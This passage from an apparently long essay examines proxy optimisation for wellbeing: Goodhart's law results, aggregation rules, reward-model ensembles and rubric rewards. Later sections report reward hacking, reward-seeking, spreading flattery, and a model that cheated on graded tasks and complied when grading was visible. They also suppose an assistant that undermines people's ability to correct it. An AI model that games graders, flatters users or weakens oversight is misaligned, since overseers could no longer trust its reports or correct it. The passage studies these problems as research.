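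Abundance would make an incomplete list look even safer, but only if goods simply add up. If new technology raised the limit on the squares from 100 to 900, measuring a single good would lead to a utility of 30, higher than anything possible before. The other three goods would be at zero, however, and someone who thinks, like Nussbaum, that a surplus of one good can't make up for a shortage of another would call that a disaster.

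### When one missing good is enough

In that example the floors at zero limit the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify conditions under which leaving out even one good can reduce utility without limit. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any chosen level of utility. Loosely, trading one good for another must eventually stop being worthwhile. This is likely if each extra unit of a good brings less benefit than the last or requires giving up more of the others. The second condition is that at least one omitted good can fall far enough. They prove that when the first condition holds, for any level of utility, however low, there is some floor deep enough that full optimisation ends at or below that level of utility.

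A different limit on resources shows how this happens. Suppose that utility is still the sum of four goods, but now their exponentials can add up to at most 4:

*e*^a + *e*^b + *e*^c + *e*^d ≤ 4

The best possible state has every good at 0, where each uses *e*⁰ = 1 of the four units of resources, and its utility is 0. If the designers measure only three of the four goods, the system drives the fourth down to −10, the lowest level allowed, which frees nearly a quarter of the resources. Each measured good then rises to ln(4/3), or about 0.29, and utility falls to about 3 × 0.29 − 10 = −9.1.

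Reducing the omitted good from 0 to −3 frees 0.95 units of resources, while reducing it from −3 to −10 frees only 0.05 more. The system still makes the second reduction because even a small gain in resources raises the score, and losing more of the omitted good doesn't lower it.

| Goods measured | Final utility, squares with floors at 0 | Final utility, exponentials with floors at −10 |
|---|---|---|
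| 1 | 10 | −28.6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −18.6 |
| 3 | 17.3 | −9.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |

Every added measure helps in both columns. But with the deeper floors, someone who measured three of the four goods would still get a terrible result, and the scores for those three wouldn't show it.

The philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to these conditions in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The first is that the theorem shows only that optimisation would do great harm if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. Suppose happiness and beauty both matter, and each extra unit of either takes twice the resources of the last. In Neth's example, maximising happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than starting with 3 units of each, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. The second objection is that the first condition rules out any utility function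 with a worst possible value, although a proxy can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Both objections are fair, and Neth looks instead at the best achievable states. If some omitted good is above its floor in all of them, full optimisation can't reach any of them. This conclusion is more modest because people could fall short of the best states and still be better off than they were.

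When someone chooses what to add to a measure of wellbeing, how bad each item can get matters more than the number of items. A person can't spend less than zero hours with friends, but pain can get very bad. Leaving out a source of suffering is therefore probably more dangerous than leaving out a source of enrichment, even if people would normally rank the two as equally important.

### How to combine the measures

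Even a complete list can produce a bad result if the formula that combines its items is wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study scores that rise with every good people care about but trade those goods off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a score avoids waste, because it leads to a state in which no good can rise without another falling. But any such state, including the one people like least, is ranked highest by some score of this type.

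Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant and has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction. It could buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They prove that scores that lead to such bad results exist, but acknowledge that they haven't shown how likely a designer is to end up with one.

In the four-good example with squares, if the designers measure everything but count one good twice as much as they should, utility ends at 18.9 instead of 20. If they count it three times as much, utility ends at 17.3, the same as if they had left a good out. At ten times, it ends at 12.8, which is worse than measuring two goods and ignoring the other two. Moderate errors do little damage here because the squares mean that each further unit of a good takes more resources than the last. If resources could move between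 goods at a fixed one-to-one rate, maximizing a weighted sum would put everything into the good with the highest weight, even if that weight was only 1% too high.

Designers can change the aggregation rule so that gains in other goods make up less for the loss of one. The usual alternatives to the arithmetic mean are the geometric mean, which for five scores is the fifth root of their product, and the minimum.

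| Scores on five goods | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10, 10, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 6, 6, 6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (10, 10, 10, 10, 1) | 8.2 | 6.3 | 1 |

A system that maximised the mean would choose the life in the first row, which lacks one good entirely, over the balanced life in the second. The other two rules favour the balanced life. But under the geometric mean, which the Human Development Index has used since 2010, a small increase in the missing good, from 0 to 0.78, is enough for the lopsided life to score as high as the balanced one.

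The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. If researchers relabelled a scale from 0 to 10 as one from 2 to 12, the lopsided life in the first row would score 8.4 and the balanced one 8. The minimum avoids this problem as long as researchers relabel every scale the same way. But it requires a 6 for health to be as good as a 6 for friendship, which is hard to establish, and it rises only when the worst item improves.

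No aggregation rule protects a good that the score leaves out. In the four-good example, a system that maximised the lower of revenue and engagement would still end at (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), because it could keep taking resources from the omitted goods and splitting them between the two it measured.

Strict rules also work badly when an item on the list is out of date. Suppose the fifth good is having a paid job, and machines have made jobs rare and unimportant. People without jobs who were flourishing in every other way would still score 0 under the minimum, and a government that maximised the minimum would put all its effort into creating jobs. A mean would give these people 8 instead of 10, which is a much smaller mistake. So although the minimum is the best of the three rules at preventing neglect, it is also the worst when the list needs revising.

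### Errors among the highest scores

These examples all assume accurate measures, but real measures contain errors, and an optimiser tends to find them. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that controls two railway switches. Its score is right about three of the four possible settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. Maximising this score would always cause the crash, while choosing settings at random would usually avoid it.

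El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask when this happens to a measure that is accurate on the whole. They write the measure as the goal plus an error:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

An optimiser keeps only the options with the highest values of *M*. Whether those options are also good depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors almost never occur under a normal distribution, but they do occur under a power law, where a tenfold increase in size always makes errors rarer by the same factor.

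When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options falls towards zero extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving on average. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponentially distributed, the goal eventually stops improving, but further optimisation does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law. With the same goal and power-law errors, they find a *strong* version, in which the goal improves at first and then gets worse until the top options are no better on average than options chosen at random.

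The goal can contribute at most 1 to an option's score, so nearly all of a score of 1,000 must come from error. Choosing between options with such scores therefore mostly means comparing their errors.

Proxy collapse can be worse if large errors are more common among bad options. For example, the most harmful drugs might also distort patients' reports the most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average error is zero at every level of the goal, yet the goal falls without limit as the score rises.

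They also give a rule of thumb for how selective an optimiser can safely be when errors follow a power law. The table compares it with their rough limit for normal errors.

| Correlation between measure and goal | Narrowest safe selection, power-law errors | Narrowest safe selection, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about the top 49% | about the top 12% |
| 0.99 | about the top 14% | about 1 option in 50 billion |

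A correlation of 0.9 would be excellent for a measure of wellbeing, but if the errors follow a power law, such a measure can safely be used for little more than discarding the worse half of the options. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures assume that the errors are unrelated to the goal, and they suit a goal that can't take extreme values. If the goal also has a heavy tail, problems start only under stronger selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, they appear only when the optimiser selects about one option in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the measure works well even under extreme selection.

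Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal. With normal distributions, the outcome stays benign as long as the goal varies more than the error. But in a heavy-tailed case where large errors go with low values of the goal, optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the danger can't be judged from the weight of the tail alone.

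*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) builds on both papers to argue that the strong version is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. It is hard to judge whether this holds for wellbeing without data on the tails, which Majka and El-Mhamdi think researchers should collect. A single survey answer from 0 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 10 points, so it can't have a power-law error. Measures without an upper limit, such as the number of desires a person has satisfied or the money they would pay to avoid a risk, are more exposed to such errors. Capping a measure removes the largest errors, but it also makes a false top score indistinguishable from a true one.

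### Several measures of the same good

Averaging *n* measures of one good divides the typical error by √*n* if their errors are independent and equal in size. The average of four such measures, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, would have a correlation of 0.97. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule, an optimiser could then select the top 24% instead of the top 49%. It would take about twelve such measures to match a single one with a correlation of 0.99.

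However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that an average is as heavy-tailed as the worst measure in it. Suppose the chance that a measure overstates someone's health by more than *x* points is 1/*x*³. If one of five measures overstates it by more than 50 points and the other four are accurate, their average overstates it by more than 10. The median, the middle value of the five, overstates it by more than 10 points only if at least three of the measures do.

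| Method | Chance of overstating by more than 10 points | Chance of overstating by more than 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Average of five | about 1 in 25,000 | about 1 in 25 million |
| Median of five | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |

Averaging makes large errors 25 times rarer, but an error ten times larger is still only a thousand times less likely, just as with one measure. A sufficiently selective optimiser will still find those errors. Adding a heavy-tailed measure to four good ones can even do harm, because it gives the average a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest using methods from robust statistics, which deals with extreme errors. The median is the simplest of these methods.

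A median would be a bad way to combine different goods, though. The lopsided life with scores of (10, 10, 10, 10, 0) has a median of 10, because a missing good affects the median as little as an extreme error does. Someone with five measures of each good could take the median for each good separately, then combine those medians with a rule that lowers the overall score when any good is lacking.

### Errors with a common cause

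The gains from averages and medians depend on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *c*, the variance of the error in an average of *n* measures is

variance = σ² × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

where σ² is the variance of a single measure's error. As *n* grows, the second term disappears and the first one stays. If *c* is 0.5, measures that each correlate at 0.9 with the goal can never reach an average that correlates at more than about 0.95, even if there are thousands of them. The lonely man who believed that his AI companion loved him made errors of this kind in two surveys.

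Optimisation can create correlations between the errors in different measures. Suppose five survey questions about a person's life have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. A test on people the AI system has never met would find no correlation between these errors. The system then finds that it can persuade people that their lives are going well, which adds 2 points to each answer. If half of the plans it considers use persuasion, the errors in any two answers correlate at 0.5 across all the plans.

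Testing the questions again after optimisation might not reveal the problem either. If the system ends up using persuasion in every plan, every answer is 2 points too high. Because this shared error is constant, the correlation between the errors returns to zero, and the five questions appear to confirm each other.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that fooling one evaluator may be easy but fooling all of them at once is harder, which is a reason to give students several exams. This is true if each evaluator has to be fooled separately. If one change in a person's beliefs can raise their answers to every question on a wellbeing survey, adding a blood test gives more protection than adding ten more questions.

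### A recommender that misjudges addiction

A system's effect on its users can also make a good measure fail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated recommender. Each piece of content is represented by a number, and the user has an original preference of 0.2. After each recommendation, the user says whether they would have liked a higher or lower number, and the recommender adjusts its next choice. But the user's current preference drifts towards the content they have consumed, which represents addiction. The user is more satisfied when the content is closer to their current preference.

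Designers test settings on a model of the user to choose how strongly the recommender reacts to each answer. The model has the right original preference and satisfaction formula, but it underestimates how easily the user gets addicted. Across 100,000 settings, predicted and actual satisfaction over 100 rounds correlated at 0.8.

Predicted satisfaction was a useful guide to the settings in general but almost worthless for picking the best one. The setting with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, gave the user an actual satisfaction of only 986, less than 2% of the 56,539 that the best setting gave.

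El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems, and its formula probably exaggerates the effect. A perfect match in a single round is worth 100,000 points, and a miss of 0.1 is worth about 100. So a few near-perfect matches can decide the total, and a small mistake about the user is enough to lose them.

The example still shows a limit to adding measures. If the designers had also predicted how long people would use the service, but based that prediction on the same wrong estimate of addiction, both predictions could have favoured the same bad setting. Testing the recommender on a few real users would have helped more.

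### Changing the score during optimisation

Designers can correct the list of measures later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person can replace the score or switch the system off at regular intervals. The person should measure the goods for which extra resources currently do the most. At (1, 1, 7, 7) those are revenue and engagement, because one more unit of resources adds about 0.5 to utility when spent on either, but only about 0.07 when spent on diversity. The system could safely optimise those two goods until all four reached 5, and the person would then have to stop it.

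They prove that small steps of this kind always help, provided the system is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted good only when it needs the resources for a measured one. Without that assumption, the system might destroy a great deal of community wellbeing for a negligible gain in revenue. In the worst case, the best the person can do is switch it off immediately.

Designers could instead forbid the system to change anything outside the score. This prevents the collapse, but it may also prevent any improvement. At (1, 1, 7, 7), fixing diversity and community wellbeing at 7 leaves only 2 of the 100 units of resources for revenue and engagement, and the current split of those 2 units is already the best one.

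Combining the two methods works much better. At each step, the person measures only the good that most needs resources and the good that least needs them, and the system leaves the others alone. The system could first trade diversity for revenue, moving from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7) and raising utility from 16 to 18. It could then trade community wellbeing for engagement, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20. Measuring two goods at a time achieves as much here as measuring all four at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this method always converges on the best state.

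But the person has to know which goods most need resources, including those that are hard to measure. So the method moves the problem of coverage from the score to the person who revises it. The system must also leave unlisted goods alone, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agree is difficult, and not interfere with the person's ability to change the score. An assistant that persuaded people they no longer need friends would interfere with that ability without touching any controls.

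The proof also requires that the world change only a little between revisions. In the four-good example, a yearly review would come too late if the system could get from the best point to the end in a month.

### Limiting how hard the system optimises

Designers can also keep a flawed score but optimise it less strongly. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents on rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation got stronger.

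Their explanation is geometric. The possible ways of behaving form a solid with flat sides, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the true reward increases in roughly the same direction, it rises as well. When training reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and follow that side, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

This leads to a stopping rule for designers who know the maximum distance between the two directions. They stop as soon as progress on the proxy is slow enough that some true reward within that range might be falling. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If designers underestimate how far apart the proxy and the true reward are, the rule may not help. This is a serious weakness in radically new conditions, because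 an estimate made in the old ones could be badly wrong.

No fixed amount of optimisation is safe in every case. In the four-good example, a system that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) should stop when the score reaches 71% of its maximum, while one that starts at (5, 5, 5, 5) should not optimise at all.

A *quantiliser* limits optimisation in another way, by choosing at random from a top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. If it chooses from the top 24%, no option is more than about four times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random choice from all the options. A disastrous plan that would come up once in a million random choices would come up at most about once in 240,000. Gentler optimisation and more accurate measures work well together, because better measures allow designers to choose from a narrower fraction.

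Better measures alone may not be enough for a very capable system. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much information a fixed score needs if it is based purely on a system's outcomes. Designers have to describe enough safe outcomes that at least one is attainable, and if each has a one-in-a-million chance, they need about a million. For an advanced coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the score could need millions or billions of terabytes.

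That estimate makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. But people generalise, and someone who knows that a famine in one country is bad doesn't need separate information to judge a famine in another. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the amount of information needed could still be impractically large if each group is as hard to attain as a single outcome.

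They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, and however little information designers can provide, there is some score that will improve on the starting point if it is optimised by some limited amount. The proof doesn't identify the score or the amount. Developers often limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour or by ending training early, but both methods reduce what the system can achieve. The first also assumes that the earlier behaviour is still safe, which might not be true if conditions have changed radically for reasons other than the optimisation.

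## Experiments with combined rewards in AI training

Developers of language models often optimise imperfect scores very hard, so their experiments can test some of the mathematics of combined measures. Because people can't rate millions of answers, the reward in training comes from a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people will approve of. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested is an example.

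Past a certain point, higher predicted approval may come with worse answers. This is a case of proxy collapse that AI researchers call *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied it cheaply in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised answers to score well on one of those models, and then checked the answers against the gold scores.

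### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar set-up to test *ensembles*, groups of reward models that all predict the same thing. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only random details such as the order of the examples. They then combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

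score = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A value of 0.5 worked best in their main test. Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7, while all five give a slightly better answer 2.5 points.

| Scores from the five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

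The mean favours the first answer because of one error, and the two more cautious rules favour the second.

In the first test, a chatbot wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble chose the best. All three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement between human raters, the improvement reached about 75%. With the mislabelled data, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the cautious rules did not.

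In the second test, the chatbot learned from the scores through reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by also adding a small penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times larger, which made the final answers noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using human judgements or labels instead of a gold model's. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with separate *pretraining* (the early training on general text) each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. The researchers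 therefore couldn't tell from familiar data which reward model would work best under optimisation.

Ensembles again did better than single reward models, especially when each member was pretrained separately. Some errors remained because all the members made them. In one ensemble, every reward model gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts, and models trained to write factual summaries made them too short.

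These results fit the theory that averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. They also suggest that combining wellbeing measures would have the same limit. If five models were trained on data from people whose friends were all human, they might all treat frequent affectionate messages as a sign of friendship. All five could then make the same mistake about messages from AI companions. Disagreement between the models would be a useful warning of unfamiliar conditions, but agreement would be only weak evidence that the measures still work.

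Ensembles that use less compute may make this worse. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three separate output layers performed about as well as three full models. But the three outputs share nearly all of the same network, so they are less likely to make different mistakes.

### Rewards with separate limits

Developers also combine rewards that measure different things. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a real person's reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They judged the results by an average of other measures of the text's quality and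 variety.

When the model was trained on either reward alone, overall quality rose and then fell. The reward level at which quality starts to fall is called the reward's *proxy point*. The best levels when both rewards were used differed from those found for each reward alone, so designers can't test each measure separately and then combine the limits.

The usual way to combine rewards is to add them up with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues instead kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. The training objective was

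closeness + Σ *weight* × (*reward* − *proxy point*)

with one term for each reward. The weights change during training. If a reward's proxy point is 0.20 and its current level is 0.17, its weight goes up and the model works harder on it. At 0.23 the weight goes down, and it can become negative, which pushes the reward back towards 0.20.

This method produced better text than fixed weights did, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. A version that treated the proxy points as minimums did slightly worse, possibly because one reward kept rising past its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, still uses minimums, setting a required level of performance for each secondary objective. Such minimums resemble Nussbaum's thresholds for capabilities. A minimum prevents neglect of a measured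 good, but it doesn't stop a system from raising the measure past the point where it is useful.

The limits have to be fairly accurate, since setting both 10% too high or too low led to worse results. To find the right levels, designers need some access to what they really care about, if only through occasional human ratings. A government could similarly stop rewarding schools for extra teaching hours once those hours no longer added to pupils' knowledge, but only if it had another way to test knowledge. If AI tutors then changed how children learned, the government would have to find the limit again. Moskovitz and colleagues tried only two rewards, and they say their method needs testing with more.

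### Rewards made of written criteria

More recently, researchers have built rewards from *rubrics*, lists of written criteria for a good answer to a particular question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents this as a generalisation of training on questions with checkable answers, where the rubric has a single criterion, that the answer is correct. With several criteria, an AI grader decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is

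reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a user asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for naming two possible causes and 2 for asking about other symptoms. An answer that does the first two gets (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8.

Rubrics can improve training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which combining rubrics with checkable answers did better than using either alone. But a rubric is still a proxy, and in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how models exploit it.

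The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on thousands of medical and science questions. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger AI models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of each. During training, they took the criteria that the grader judged newly met and calculated what share the whole panel rejected. They also had AI judges who hadn't seen the rubric compare the model's answers from before and after training on a scale from 1 to 7.

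| Questions and grader | New passes that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weaker grader | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medical, stronger grader | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, weaker grader | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, stronger grader | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker grader reached its highest score, 0.293, after 200 training steps, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger grader, the score was still rising at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

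The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% it gave credit for something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. Adding more graders of this kind would probably make errors rarer without eliminating any type.

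### What the rubric left out

The rubric remained flawed even with a stronger grader. In the medical run with that grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges from the same panel who did not use it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made answers more complete (+1.07 points) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

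Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or on leaving something out. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria about what to include, up from 27.6%, but did slightly worse on the others. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not change the weights to see if the problem went away. The judges without a rubric could also have undervalued completeness, which matters in medicine, but that would not explain the false claims.

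The result resembles the theorem that a system will sacrifice the goods its score omits. It also suggests a problem for objective lists of wellbeing. Fletcher's list, for example, names six goods and no evils, so a score based on it would reward friendships and achievements but have no separate entry for humiliation or pain. Adding more goods would not fix this.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a sign of trouble that can be detected without a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the model learned, and it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Tracking the gap is an easy way to decide when to stop training. But it measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

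Some remedies have the same limit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so that the model never has a fixed list to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that methods like this don't fix defects in the rubric, and proposes correcting it before training.

### Why more criteria might encourage reward-seeking

Adding criteria could also affect which general strategy a model learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during training. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is seeking reward, which means working out what the grader will score highly and providing it.

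Suppose developers have a budget of 1,000 training attempts. If all of them involve one task, the model can practise the skill for it 1,000 times. If they are split evenly across 100 tasks, it practises each specific skill only 10 times, but guessing what the grader will reward could increase its reward in all 1,000 attempts. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, found the same tendency in a toy model, where enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very unlikely at the start.

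*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports simulations in which a trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it happened to accompany good answers. For example, suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.4. If training scales each kind's share by its reward relative to the overall average of 0.5, flattering answers rise from 50% to 60% of the total after one round (0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5), whether or not the flattery caused the higher rewards.

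*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about reward-seeking. The researchers took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of training and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

This may count against simply adding criteria to a wellbeing score. An assistant could learn a little about helping people from each criterion, such as sleep, friendship, learning or money, while being rewarded under all of them for finding out how the assessment works. It might then do well on every measure by influencing the assessment. This prediction applies most clearly when the criteria change from one situation to the next, because an assistant that faced the same 20 criteria every time would practise all of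 them at every attempt.

But reward-seeking isn't the only strategy that works widely. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic does too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports evidence that good traits can also spread. The researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human wellbeing, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception.

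Whether an assistant learns to care about people or about its score may therefore depend on the quality of the criteria. Helping the person and seeking reward earn the same score unless the grader makes a mistake, in which case seeking reward earns more. Adding an accurate criterion that corrects some of these mistakes should reduce that advantage, while adding one that is easily fooled gives the assistant another way to score well without helping.

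A test without a visible grader might reveal the difference. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. This version cheated on other graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model at refusing dangerous requests from users. It accepted some of those requests when the researchers told it it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

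### From good answers to good lives

All of these rewards measure the quality of answers or completed tasks. A grader can check in seconds whether a reply mentions a symptom, but it may take years to find out whether advice to leave a job made someone's life better. Most of the experiments also used another AI model as the final standard. This is a reasonable way to test whether a small grader's errors grow under optimisation, but an AI panel's opinion of an answer is weak evidence about the reader's wellbeing.

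The lessons about optimisation probably apply to wellbeing measures better than the numbers do. Shared errors, misplaced limits and missing criteria could affect any score. But a 30% gain from an ensemble of reward models does not mean that combining five wellbeing surveys would help as much, because the benefit depends on how the surveys' errors are related.

Few of the tests involve radically new conditions. Eisenstein and colleagues studied a real distribution shift, but it arose because optimisation produced unusual text. *Rubric Dropout* tests models on scenarios outside their training data, and OpenAI tested its model in new subject areas. In all these cases, the people asking the questions still had ordinary bodies, jobs and relationships.

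### An experiment to compare the four theories

None of these studies compares proxies from different theories of wellbeing. Researchers could compare them in a simulated society, where they would know each person's true feelings, desires and opportunities. The simulator would record a target for each theory, while an AI assistant would have access only to imperfect proxies for those targets.

| Theory | Target in the simulator | Proxy | Possible error |
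|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Feelings at every moment | Reports of mood | A device changes the reports but not the feelings |
| Desire satisfaction | Informed desires that come true | Ratings of satisfaction | The assistant persuades people to want less |
| Objective list | Health, knowledge and friendship | Medical tests, exams and number of friends | People count AI companions as friends |
| Capability | Valuable goals within reach | Answers about what people are able to do | People forget options they once lost |

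The researchers would first adjust the proxies so that each had the same correlation with its own target in ordinary conditions, say 0.8. Otherwise a theory might do best only because it has the best instruments today. A second version of the experiment could use realistic levels of accuracy, because if what a theory counts as wellbeing is hard to measure now, it may stay hard to measure.

The researchers would then change the society, for instance by ending paid work, introducing mood implants or extending lives to 500 years. At first no assistant would try to raise the proxies, so any drop in a proxy's correlation with the target would be due to distribution shift alone. Next, they would train assistants to raise each proxy in both the old society and the new one, pausing at several points to check whether the target was still rising. Comparing the two societies would show whether raising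 a proxy stops improving the target sooner in new conditions.

The four targets have no common unit, but researchers could compare how much of the possible improvement each assistant achieves:

share achieved = (final level − starting level) / (best level − starting level)

Suppose total pleasure starts at 40, the mood-trained assistant raises it to 55, and an assistant that could see people's true feelings raises it to 70. The mood-trained assistant's share of the possible gain is 15 / 30, or 50%. If the capability target goes from 10 to 13 and the best attainable level is 20, the share is 3 / 10, or 30%. In this example, the hedonist proxy works better by its own standard, but this isn't evidence that hedonism is true. A negative share would mean that the assistant had made people worse off according to the theory it was meant to serve.

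The same experiment could test combined targets, using an average, a minimum or separate limits. If a combination represents a hybrid theory, researchers should judge it against that theory's own target. If it represents uncertainty between theories, they should report its results on all four theories, because an average could hide a disastrous result on one of them.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader to see when a model began to exploit them. Researchers could plant the errors listed in the table in the same way. They could also add a new criterion halfway through, to find out whether it improved people's lives or only gave the assistant something else to exploit. Some sessions could give the assistant no reason to expect grading.

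This design is weak because the programmers' assumptions could determine which theory wins. The hedonist proxy will pass if they assume that mood implants change feelings and leave reports honest, but it will fail if they assume that the implants distort reports and leave feelings unchanged. The programmers would need to run many versions of the society, and could ask supporters of each theory to propose conditions in which they expect the rival proxies to fail.

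Researchers could run a partial check with real people by randomly assigning volunteers who are about to retire to assistants trained on different proxies, then following their moods, aims, health, friendships and opportunities for several years. Retirement is a much smaller change than the end of paid work for everyone, since most retirees have savings or a pension and know others who have already stopped working. But the experiment would at least show whether proxies learned from people with jobs still work after those people retire.
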